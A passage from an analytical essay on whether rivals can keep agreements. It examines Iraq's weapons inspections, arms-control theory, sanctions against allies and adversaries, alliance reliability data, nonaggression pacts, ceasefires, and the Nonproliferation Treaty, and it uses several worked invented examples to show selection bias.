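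Still, warships differed from armies in other ways. Only a few countries built battleships, so a naval treaty needed few signatures, while a limit on armies had to satisfy every power in Europe. The comparison is strong evidence that ease of counting mattered, and what officials wrote at the time supports it, but it can't show that inspections were the only obstacle to limiting armies.

### Iraq and its inspectors, 1991–2003

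After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, explains that under the resolution, sanctions would be lifted only if Iraq disarmed, and that Iraq had to prove it had done so. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected nuclear sites, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, inspected chemical, biological and missile sites.

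The inspectors eliminated most of Iraq's banned weapons even without full Iraqi cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, the record of a panel held while Washington was debating what to do next. The inspections still did not reassure the United States, which invaded in 2003, largely to end weapons programmes that no longer existed. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

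A closed deal was impossible because American intelligence could not see enough of what Iraq was doing. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and kept most of its biological programme secret for years afterwards. The inspectors learned the full extent only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family quarrel. By 2002 American analysts had little direct evidence of continuing programmes, and they took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things.

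Coe and Vaynman argue that an open deal failed because thorough inspections threatened Saddam's life. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents on inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible both for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and senior officials discussed the risk that admitting inspectors posed to the regime. Senior Americans took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide.

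This case weakens the argument for relying on neutral inspectors. UNSCOM worked for the United Nations, but a government with its own interests in Iraq still infiltrated it. A state that knows this history may doubt any promise that inspectors will report only on compliance.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter, explains Iraq's behaviour differently. It argues that until about 1998 the main obstacle was Saddam's belief that nothing he did would end sanctions. In August 1991 he complained to advisers that he had given up his missiles and other weapons and had received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq made concessions when it saw some hope of relief, as in 1991, and stopped when the hope faded. For the period after 1998, the chapter gives more weight to fears about the regime's security. By then the Clinton administration had made clear that sanctions would last as long as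 Saddam stayed in power.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that both new admissions and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions on Iraq less likely. Saddam also struggled to control the subordinates who had to carry out his decisions.

These accounts weaken Coe and Vaynman's claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. If Saddam expected sanctions to last regardless, he would have gained nothing from complete openness. The obstructed visits fit Coe and Vaynman's explanation well but are not conclusive. The Special Security Office hid both weapons secrets and Saddam, so historians, like the inspectors, cannot tell from a blocked visit alone which it was hiding.

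The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro doubt that any inspections could have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman answer that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, proved this at modest cost. But the group worked while American forces occupied Iraq. Its success shows that enough access can settle the question, though it probably doesn't show that a functioning government could have granted that much access.

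In each explanation, the United States was part of the problem. It could not credibly promise to keep its spies out of the inspection teams or to lift sanctions if Iraq complied. The usual worry is that the inspected state will cheat, but Iraq also had good reason to doubt the United States.

### What three settings can prove

Coe and Vaynman's third setting is the Cold War. The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, after adjusting for inflation. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the trade-off may explain a substantial portion of all failures to control arms. The figure certainly shows that their cases were not trivial, but it measures how much states spent during these arms races, not how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented.

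They also chose the settings themselves, to vary the period, the weapons and the countries. This is a sensible way to see how widely a theory applies, but a poor way to estimate how often the trade-off blocks an agreement. That estimate would require a list of failed negotiations selected without regard to why they failed. None of the three settings involves talks between allies alone, so the comparison between rivals and allies is still inferred from the model.

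The severity of the trade-off is also hard to measure, because the evidence for it is mostly what officials said about inspections, and they can have other reasons for saying it. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. Officials' views of the danger can also change faster than the weapons do. Soviet leaders stopped regarding inspections as a serious danger in the mid-1980s, partly because they decided that their generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment. A severe trade-off may therefore sometimes be a result of bad relations rather than a separate cause of failure.

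### Agreements in times of political upheaval

The trade-off better explains which weapons rivals can limit than when they will limit them. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that governments often reach agreements when political upheaval, such as a new leader, a change of cabinet or mass protests, makes them less sure what the other side wants.

Vaynman measures uncertainty by how confident a state is about whether its opponent has strong reasons to cheat. A state that puts the chance at 90% is fairly certain, and so is one that puts it at 10%. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%. Upheaval moves a confident state's estimate towards 50% from either direction, and Vaynman calls these two shifts hedging and risking.

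States hedge when they have been restraining themselves informally and upheaval makes one of them less sure that the other will continue. That state then has a reason to write the arrangement down and add some light exchange of information. Risking occurs between enemies. A state that signed nothing because it was sure its enemy would cheat may risk an agreement once it sees some chance that the enemy would comply, but only with intensive monitoring.

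A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why there are few monitored agreements at either end of the scale. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state if the other side complies. If the other side cheats, the state loses 5 without monitoring but only 1 with it, because it finds out in time to respond. Monitoring itself subtracts 0.5 from the state's payoff, and the state gets 0 if neither side restrains itself.

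| Chance that the other side complies | Value of restraint without monitoring | Value of restraint with monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6 | 2.3 | Informal restraint |
| 70% | 0.6 | 1.3 | Monitored agreement |
| 40% | −1.8 | 0.1 | Monitored agreement |
| 10% | −4.2 | −1.1 | No restraint |

A fall from 95% to 70% is hedging, and a rise from 10% to 40% is risking. (The table has only one level of monitoring, whereas Vaynman expects hedgers to choose less of it than enemies do.)

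On Vaynman's account, rivals can agree to limit their weapons before relations improve, contrary to the common view. A government can do so without believing that a reformer has taken over on the other side, and even while thinking that the other side will probably cheat, as in the 40% row. In hedging, states that used to trust each other sign a formal agreement when they become less confident, so a new treaty can be a sign that relations are getting worse.

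For enemies, the theory is less of a departure than it first appears. A state that moves from 10% to 40% has become more hopeful, and some people would call that an improvement in relations. Vaynman adds that the improvement can be slight, can come from ignorance rather than good news, and need not amount to trust. Uncertainty and better relations are also hard to separate in practice. A new leader who creates uncertainty may also want better relations, and a researcher who looks back at a successful treaty already knows whether the leader did. Vaynman tests the theory with statistics and case studies, which include the INF Treaty and agreements between India and Pakistan and between Egypt and Israel.

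Vaynman's theory is about how agreements begin, but political upheaval could also help end them. A new government that makes an old enemy seem less predictable may sign a treaty that the next government abandons. Risking an agreement also depends on intensive monitoring, which is dangerous under Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. After a change of leadership in Beijing or Washington, the other government might decide that an agreement was worth trying, but the two would still need a way to check compliance that neither considered a threat.

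## Sanctions data on allies and adversaries

Economic sanctions are a common response, short of war, when one state catches another breaking an agreement. Governments impose them on both allies and adversaries, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two groups.

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) defines economic coercion as disrupting economic exchange with another state, or threatening to, unless it meets a stated political demand. The definition covers suspended aid and refused loans as well as embargoes. The state that makes the demand is the sender, and the other state is the target.

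### Why an adversary refuses what a friend accepts

In Drezner's theory, an adversary has more to lose by giving in to sanctions than an ally does. Any target that concedes loses whatever the sender demanded. It may also face a stronger sender in the next dispute, and one that has learned that pressure works. An adversary expects more disputes, so it gives weight to these future losses, while an ally mostly compares the immediate losses from conceding and resisting.

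In this invented example, the target would lose 10 by enduring sanctions and 6 by meeting the demand. If it gives in and the two states come into conflict again, it loses another 8. When the chance of further conflict is 0.1, the expected loss from conceding is 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.8, so the target gives in. When the chance is 0.8, the expected loss is 12.4, so the target prefers the sanctions. The last column of the table shows the largest demand the target would accept, assuming the future loss shrinks in proportion to the demand.

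| Chance of further conflict | Cost of conceding | Response | Largest demand the target would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.8 | Concedes | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | Indifferent | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 12.4 | Refuses | 4.8 |

An adversary will still accept a small demand, so the theory predicts smaller concessions from adversaries and not a complete refusal to concede.

Expecting conflict has the opposite effect on the sender. Suppose sanctions lower the sender's payoff by 4 and the target's by 10. If the target holds out, a sender that cares only about its own payoff loses 4, so it would rather not impose them. But if it subtracts half of the target's payoff from its own, as rivals did in the earlier example of relative gains, the target's loss adds 5 and the sender gains 1 overall. This implies that governments will sanction adversaries often but get little from them. They will threaten allies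 only when sanctions would hurt the target much more than the sender, and will then get a lot.

Drezner illustrates this with two cases from the early 1990s. A United Nations embargo cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, but Saddam Hussein did not give up any of Kuwait until an American-led coalition retook it by force. In the other case, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to press for a freeze on new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the June 1992 election, partly because of the dispute. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to the freeze.

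The cases fit the theory imperfectly. The Israeli government that Washington first pressured did not give in, and it took an election to change the policy. A friendly state might also refuse if it doubted, as Saddam later did, that conceding would end the sanctions. In the example, a 0.4 chance that sanctions would continue anyway adds 4 to what the ally loses by conceding, raising the total from 6.8 to 10.8.

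### Drezner's tests

Drezner tested the theory on 116 cases that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled. He examined when governments threaten sanctions, how much targets concede and how long sanctions last. He had already reported strong statistical support for the theory in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998).

Researchers can't directly observe how much conflict a government expected, so Drezner used the two states' alignment as a proxy. Formal allies count as expecting little conflict and long-standing rivals as expecting a lot. Drezner admits that pairs in between are harder to classify, and that a researcher might be tempted to code them to suit the theory. Alignment also correlates with trade, aid and military protection, any of which could make an ally give in.

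The list is also incomplete. In *Statistical tests*, a chapter of the book, Drezner (1999) quotes the compilers' admission that they had missed sanctions that major powers imposed "in comparative secrecy" for modest goals. Many of the missing targets are probably allies. When the United States pressed South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, for example, it kept the pressure secret until afterwards. The list would miss both successful and failed secret threats, so it is hard to know which way the omissions bias the comparison.

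Drezner's case studies are more helpful in that they compare targets that faced similar demands. In the 1990s Russia put economic pressure on the fourteen other former Soviet republics and made much the same formal demands of each. It was far stronger than any of them, but allies such as Belarus and the Central Asian republics conceded much more than adversaries such as Ukraine and the Baltic states. Drezner also judged that American sanctions would have hurt both South Korea in the 1970s and North Korea in the 1990s. South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme, while North Korea would not meet all the American demands without compensation.

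However, similar demands can be much harder for one government to accept than for another. South Korea could rely on an American promise to defend it, while North Korea would have been giving up a weapon it wanted against the United States. A government in Belarus that already wanted close ties with Moscow may not have minded some of Russia's demands. So adversaries' greater dislike of the demands may explain part of what Drezner attributes to fear of later conflict.

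### Success rates and what they leave out

The most quoted comparison comes from a larger version of the same list. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) uses 174 case studies, divided into 204 episodes. It counts an episode as a success if the sender got at least part of what it wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* gives the success rates by the two states' prior relations: 46% when cordial, 33% when neutral and 18% when antagonistic.

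Senders tend to ask more of their enemies, so the gap of 28 percentage points may not be strong evidence that rivals are harder to deal with. Hufbauer counts 16 successes in 35 attempts since 1970 to get a modest policy change, such as the release of a political prisoner, and only 15 in 53 attempts at more ambitious goals, such as weakening the target's military. These success rates differ by about 17 points, so a different mix of demands could explain a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

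Selection could explain more of it. If Drezner is right that senders threaten allies only when they have a large advantage, almost any target would be inclined to give in under the conditions of the allied episodes on the list. A sender that threatened allies as freely as it threatens enemies would presumably succeed less often. The 46% figure appears to support Drezner's theory, but the theory is also a reason not to take the figure at face value.

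The political scientist Robert Pape objected in 1997 that the compilers had miscoded many cases, and that the few apparent successes of sanctions were really due to military threats. *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (National Academies, 2000) describes how both sides of this debate cited the same overall success rate of 34%. Some scholars thought it was higher than sceptics had claimed, and others doubted the methods behind it. Pape's objection might widen the gap between friends and enemies. Hufbauer notes that most of the successes against antagonistic states involved force or the threat of it, so recoding those as failures would lower the 18% success rate against such states.

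### Later tests, with threats included

*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) lists several earlier studies of alliances, and their results are mixed. Lam and Allen, like Drezner, found that sanctions worked better against allies. Drury, and later Krustev and Morgan, found no such effect. Nooruddin and Early found that American sanctions were less effective against allies. Nooruddin also found that they were less effective against antagonistic states, which suggests that neutral states were the easiest targets.

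In a master's thesis, *Prior Political Relations Works*, Benalcazar Jativa (2018) pooled 60 estimates from 18 studies of how earlier relations affect the success of sanctions. Good relations had a statistically significant positive effect in 68% of the estimates and a significant negative effect in none. But the pattern of results suggested that researchers had reported large positive estimates more readily than small ones (publication bias). Correcting for this lowered the weighted average from 0.675 to 0.139, or to 0.079 with a simpler version of the correction.

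These numbers are regression coefficients, which can be converted roughly into success rates. If sanctions succeed 33% of the time when relations are neutral, and each step from antagonistic to neutral to cordial has an effect of 0.139, the success rate would be about 28–30% against antagonistic states and 36–38% against friendly ones, instead of 18% and 46%. The conversion is rough because the studies used different models and measured relations in different ways. Three quarters of the 60 estimates also measured success using some edition of the Hufbauer list, so the 60 are not independent tests.

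The most thorough test on other data found no reliable effect. Bapat and colleagues used the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset (TIES), which covers 1971–2000 and includes sanctions that a government threatened but never imposed. They tested 18 factors that other scholars had thought important on 842 cases, running a regression for every possible combination of the factors, 262,143 in all. An effect that appears in only some of these regressions may depend on which factors a researcher chose to include.

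Neither a formal alliance nor a long-standing rivalry had a consistent effect on success, whether the analysis covered threats, imposed sanctions or both. The rivalries came from the dispute-based list by Klein and colleagues. Two factors consistently made success more likely: severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution. Controlling for too many factors does not seem to explain the lack of a consistent alliance effect, since some regressions included few other factors or none.

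A test that includes threats should be fairer. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that most successful coercion ends before the sender imposes sanctions. A target that would give in under sanctions does better to give in at the threat and avoid the damage. Lists of imposed sanctions therefore omit many of the targets that were most willing to concede, and if allies are more willing, they omit allied successes in particular. But when Bapat and colleagues looked at 664 threats separately, alliance still had no consistent effect.

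The TIES result contradicts the claim that allies concede more often. It is weaker evidence against Drezner's theory, which is about the size of concessions. Bapat and colleagues counted any partial concession or negotiated settlement as a success, so a small concession from an adversary counted as much as a large one from an ally. Formal alliance is also only a rough measure of how much conflict two governments expect.

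Dependence on the sender could also explain some of the concessions that friends make. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* found that American threats from 1960 to 2010 succeeded more often against states that received more American aid. Such a state might give in because it needs the money, no matter how many disputes it expects. If so, a rival might also concede if it depended heavily on the sender, and an ally that did not might refuse.

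Drezner still holds the theory. In lecture slides from January 2026, *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, he lists low expectations of future conflict among the conditions for success, and calls the overall record of sanctions across five datasets mediocre. The slides summarise his view of the field and do not report a new test. The evidence overall suggests that friends give in somewhat more readily than enemies, but that the difference is much smaller than the gap between 46% and 18%. In the TIES data, there may be no difference in how often they give in.

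### Allies as unreliable partners

Sanctions also test whether allies cooperate, because an embargo works badly if other states keep trading with the target. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Lisa Martin argued that a state must convince potential partners that it is serious before they will join. In Drezner's summary, a great power can do this by accepting sanctions that are visibly costly to itself. On this account, even friendly governments want assurance that they will not bear the costs alone.

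American allies often don't join sanctions at all. In a reply to Hufbauer, Bryan Early describes a study of nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. Early looked for "sanctions busters", countries whose trade with the target rose sharply after the sanctions began. A single sanctions buster made the sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year. The closest military allies of the United States were far more likely than other countries to become sanctions busters. Trade with Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France helped Cuba withstand the American embargo, and trade with some European allies did the same for Iran.

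This counts against the assumption that a shared enemy or a defence treaty makes states reliable partners in general. An ally can profit from trading with the embargoed country and still expect American protection. But many of these countries broke no agreement, because they had never promised to join the embargo, and most of what Early found is better described as a failure to reach an agreement.

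A second study comes closer to testing whether states keep their promises. Early and Robert Spice examined 164 sanctions episodes involving the organisations that most often impose sanctions, including the UN, the European Union and the Arab League. When the EU or the Arab League required its members to take part, they mostly stopped undercutting the sanctions through trade. The change was especially notable in the EU, whose members were otherwise more likely than other countries to bust sanctions. Early and Spice argue that smaller organisations can watch their members more closely than the UN can, and note that states routinely violated UN sanctions on Iraq and Libya.

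So the same friendly states behaved differently when they had a formal obligation and someone was checking. This fits the theory that monitoring and enforcement matter, and suggests that allies need them too. However, Early and Spice also expect members of small organisations to agree more about whether to impose sanctions. The EU may have obtained compliance partly because it asked for sanctions when most members already wanted them.

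In his reply to Hufbauer, Drezner makes a similar point about coalitions in general. Sanctions by an informal group of states tend to fail because the target expects the group to fall apart. Sanctions backed by an international organisation do better because the target is less confident that it can wait them out.

### Sanctions as a way to enforce a treaty

The threat of sanctions could deter adversaries from breaking an agreement even if they seldom give in once sanctions begin. To be deterred, a government only has to expect sanctions to hurt it more than cheating would help it. And if Drezner is right that states sanction adversaries more readily than allies, a rival's threat to punish is more believable than an ally's.

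There is little direct evidence on whether the threat of sanctions deters breaches, because breaches that never happen can't be counted. Drezner's 2026 slides describe deterrence by sanctions as very difficult to prove, with some support in nonproliferation and human rights and an unclear effect on great powers. Great powers are the most able and willing to resist sanctions, and they can impose their own. The United States and China could seriously harm each other's economies, so each has a way to punish cheating but also a reason to hesitate before using it.

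A larger limit on all this evidence is that it measures whether states give in to pressure, not whether they keep treaties they chose to sign. A target that concedes usually gets only relief from the sanctions in return, whereas in a treaty the other side gives something up as well. The adversary in the example refused because conceding would weaken it in a later conflict, which added 6.4 to its loss. If the other state accepted an equal limit, neither would gain an advantage, and most of that added loss would disappear. Sanctions data therefore probably exaggerate how unwilling rivals would be to accept a balanced agreement.

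However, some concessions, such as releasing a prisoner, are single acts that everyone can see. A state that signs a limit on weapons must comply for years, even when it might be able to cheat undetected. A study of sanctions cannot show how often rivals keep to such limits.

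## Treaty and alliance data

Treaty records are more direct evidence on the claim about rivals than sanctions are, because they cover promises that governments chose to make. The claim also assumes that allies keep their promises, which political scientists have tested since the 1980s by checking whether allies joined each other's wars as agreed.

### How often allies honour their promises

Early studies found that allies of states at war fought beside them only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that an ally that stays out of a war has not necessarily broken a promise. Many treaties apply only to an attack by a particular enemy or in a particular region, and some do not require anyone to fight. When Leeds and colleagues compared what each ally did with what its treaty required, they found that alliances were reliable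 74.5% of the time.

*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, illustrates the difference with the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. The United States and Pakistan both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, but the American promise to defend other members applied only to communist aggression. The treaty therefore did not oblige the United States to fight, although an early study would have counted the United States as an ally that failed to help. Storm adds that a separate 1959 agreement did commit the United States to Pakistan's defence. Judging whether an ally kept its promises therefore requires finding every relevant treaty and reading each one closely.

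Leeds and colleagues' figure covers wars up to 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied similar rules to wars up to 2003 and got a much lower figure. According to Storm, they found states honoured 50% of all alliance commitments and 41% of promises to defend an ally. Most of the decline came after 1945. Storm counts 59 tests of defence pacts in their data before that year and 43 afterwards. Storm also quotes a rate of 13.95%, which matches 6 promises kept out of the later 43. If that is what the rate refers to, allies kept 36 of the 59 earlier promises (61%) but only 6 of the 43 later ones (14%).

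The newest estimate falls between these. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered over two hundred years and violated about one-third. They also find that alliances were less reliable after the Second World War, especially those with many members, but trace this to a few closely related cases.

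| Study | Wars covered | What the researchers counted | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early studies | Up to 1965 | Whether allies joined the war | About 25% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Whether allies did what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same, for all types of alliance | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same, for defence pacts only | 41% |
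| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | Whether states fulfilled alliances that a war triggered | About 67% |

The American cases are a reason to treat the low figures after 1945 with some caution. Storm finds five occasions in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data on which a war tested an American promise to defend an ally, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code all five as violations. One is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands that Taiwan held. The United States sent warships and escorted Taiwanese supply convoys, and Taiwan kept the islands. But Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having helped only if it lost at least 100 soldiers in battle or contributed at least 1,000 troops to the war. Storm notes that most American defence treaties only require each side to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". The United States arguably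 met that standard in 1958.

Two more of the five cases come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without attacking the other.

A more general problem is that these studies can test a promise only when there is a war, and enemies are more likely to attack a state if they doubt that its allies will help. Storm calculates that wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active afterwards. NATO is not among the tested alliances. It has invoked its mutual defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the data exclude because the attackers were not a state.

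An invented example shows how much this could matter. In 80 firm alliances, allies would keep their promises 90% of the time, and in 20 shaky ones, they would keep them 20% of the time. If enemies attacked at random, allies would keep 76% of their promises on average. But if enemies attacked 5% of the firm alliances and 50% of the shaky ones, they would test 4 firm alliances and 10 shaky ones. Allies would then keep an average of 5.6 promises out of 14, or 40%, even though the alliances were as reliable as before.

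So the two-thirds estimate probably understates how reliable allies are, but nobody can say by how much. Some alliances avoided war because they deterred an attack, and others because nobody wanted to attack them. Still, states broke about a third of the promises that wars tested, which hardly supports the idea that allies simply keep their word. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler found that the danger of a state's surroundings was a better predictor of broken alliance commitments than whether the state was a democracy.

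These rates are not a benchmark for an agreement between rivals, because a state could easily break its defence pacts and still keep its arms treaties. A defence pact requires a state to risk its soldiers for someone else, perhaps decades after signing, whereas an arms treaty requires it to refrain from doing something.

### Nonaggression pacts

A nonaggression pact is closer to what rivals might sign, since each state promises only not to attack the other. Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme (2010) studied 75 such pacts between states that were in a position to fight. They found that signing made militarized conflict less likely, though the effect weakened over time. They argue this is because a government that breaks a public promise loses credibility abroad and perhaps support at home. On this account, the rivalry continues but the pact helps control it.

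Yonatan Lupu and Paul Poast (2016) think that states sign these pacts after a rivalry has ended. Investors and potential partners may still expect trouble between two old enemies, and a pact tells them that the quarrel is over. Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?* describes how Lupu and Poast compared 137 pacts with a random sample of 10,531 cases in which states did not sign one. Pacts were more common in groups of states that included former rivals, and many followed the two world wars or the collapse of the Soviet Union. (Because the researchers chose the size of the comparison sample, it can show which states are more likely to sign, but not how often rivals do.)

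The disagreement matters for the claim about the United States and China. If Mattes and Vonnahme are right, a written promise can restrain two states that still expect to fight. If Lupu and Poast are right, the peace that follows a pact is mostly due to whatever ended the rivalry, and we can learn little from the pacts about current rivals. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know whether each rivalry had ended by the time the states signed, and scholars often disagree about that, as with Egypt and Israel.

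The lists of pacts also mix different kinds of agreement. Only 29 of Lupu and Poast's 137 have "non-aggression" in their title. Many of the others are friendship treaties, which newly independent countries signed to open diplomatic relations and arrange trade or cultural exchanges. Peace between countries that had no quarrel is not evidence that a promise restrained them. Of the 29 non-aggression pacts, 22 date from 1919 to 1941. The Soviet Union signed twelve of the 29 and Nazi Germany signed six, and neither government took them very seriously. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after the two countries signed their pact.

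Researchers disagree about the overall effect, which is unsurprising given how much the agreements in the data differ. Some agree with Mattes and Vonnahme that pacts reduce conflict, others find no effect, and a few find more conflict after a pact than without one. The pacts may not cause this additional conflict, since states may sign them when they already fear a war.

### Ceasefires between recent enemies

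Ceasefires avoid some of these difficulties. Two states that have just been fighting are surely rivals, and it is usually clear when one has broken the agreement. The question is whether the terms affect how long peace lasts, or whether some pairs of states were more likely to stay at peace whatever they signed.

Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, tested this with hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that fighting will resume at each point, given that peace has lasted until then. Stronger agreements still lasted longer after Fortna controlled for other factors that affect how long peace lasts, including how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and the two sides' relative strength. The measures that mattered included demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by a third country, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes.

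The theory of repeated bargaining would predict this. A demilitarized zone makes a surprise attack harder, so a state gains less by cheating. Peacekeepers can report who fired first, and a joint commission can keep an accident or a local commander's mistake from restarting the war. None of these measures requires the two governments to trust each other.

Stronger agreements might still be a sign of better prospects for peace. Two governments that are tired of fighting may find it easier to accept peacekeepers, and would probably have stayed at peace without them. But in *Peace Time*, the book that followed, Fortna (2018) argues that states put more work into an agreement when peace will be hard to keep. If so, the strongest agreements are used in the hardest cases, and a simple comparison would understate their effectiveness.

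*Do Stronger Cease-fire Agreements Keep Peace Longer after War?* (Chiba 2015) tried to deal with this by estimating the strength of an agreement and the length of the peace together. This allows for the possibility that something unmeasured, such as how tired the two sides are, affects both. In data on postwar peace from 1914 to 2001, stronger agreements still helped peace last longer.

Chiba also argues that the effect should grow with time. Just after a war, both sides have a similar idea of who would win the next one, so neither has much reason to start it and the agreement's terms hardly matter. Later, a change in one side's strength or leadership can make them disagree about who would win, which makes a strong agreement more useful. Two rivals limiting a new technology might be in this later situation from the start, because they have not fought and may disagree about who is ahead.

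Earlier research was less consistent, as Chiba acknowledges. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen, for example, found in 2005 that ceasefires were more likely to fail when outside powers had pressed the two sides to stop. In their view, peace depends mainly on whether the terms match what each side thinks it could get by fighting on. Outside pressure can produce an agreement that neither government would otherwise have signed.

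Even so, the ceasefire studies are the best statistical evidence that the design of an agreement can affect whether enemies keep it. Allies seldom need a ceasefire, so these studies do not show whether enemies keep agreements as well as allies do.

### Arms control and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty

Vaynman collected roughly 225 arms control agreements made since 1713, or less than one a year. The collection includes demilitarized zones and treaties that end wars, so it overlaps with the ceasefire terms Fortna studied and is not entirely separate evidence.

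The number of agreements is a poor measure of how many rivals have accepted limits, because the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), which nearly every country has joined, counts as one agreement, and so does a treaty between two neighbours. To work out how often rivals sign, a researcher would also need a list of the occasions when they could have signed but did not.

Researchers have studied the effects of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) more than those of most arms treaties. Its members other than the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes 13 statistical studies. Six found that membership was associated with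 less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries decide for themselves whether to join. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons, so the treaty did not change what they did. Others may have wanted them but joined under pressure from allies or to get civilian nuclear technology, and then found a weapons programme too risky with inspectors in the country. In other cases, a government with no interest in nuclear weapons may have joined and a later one regretted it. All these countries look the same in the data, and a government that secretly wants nuclear weapons will not admit it.

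A treaty that has no effect can appear to work very well if the countries that join already had little interest in what it bans. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80 countries have little interest in nuclear weapons and each has a 1% chance of pursuing them in a given year, while 20 interested countries each have a 10% chance. If 75 of the first group and 5 of the second join a treaty, the average chance is about 1.6% among members and 7.8% among non-members. Members are about five times less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even though joining did not change any country's chance of doing so.

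Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to remove this bias by matching. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar in this and other ways. CSIS reports that the study estimated the annual chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. Matching can only account for what researchers can measure, and a secret desire for nuclear weapons is hard to measure. But Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result.

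CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. If the estimate is roughly right, an arms treaty with inspections can change what states do. The estimate is weaker evidence about rivals because it averages over many countries, most of which have no serious military rival. India, Pakistan and Israel do have such rivals. They refused to join the treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons.

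### Why high compliance can be misleading

Rivals may therefore have a good record of keeping agreements partly because they avoid the difficult ones. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the general argument in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had noticed that states comply with most treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement was not very important. Downs and colleagues replied that states comply because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's depth as how much it changes a state's behaviour. A deeper treaty offers more benefits but makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

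The argument led to a dispute about the International Monetary Fund. Governments that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the commitment restrained them. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that signatories already differed from non-signatories, because they tended to wait to sign until they had the policies and economic conditions to comply. When von Stein included the decision to sign in the statistical model, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by matching signatories with similar non-signatories, and still found an effect.

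The result depended on how each study modelled the decision to sign, not on carelessness by either side. No statistical method can fully reconstruct why a government signed. The same uncertainty applies to studies of security treaties, where governments hide more of their reasons.

Selection can even reverse a comparison between rivals and allies. In this invented example, each kind of pair could make the same 100 deals.

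| | Deals signed | Deals kept | Share of signed deals kept | Share of possible deals signed and kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 10 | 9 | 90% | 9% |
| Allies | 80 | 64 | 80% | 64% |

The rivals signed only the ten easiest deals, while the allies also signed 70 harder ones. If the allies kept all ten of the easy deals and 54 of the harder ones, they did better than the rivals on the deals that both signed (100% against 90%). Their overall rate is lower (80%) only because they also signed the harder deals. A researcher who looked only at signed agreements would wrongly conclude that rivals are more trustworthy.

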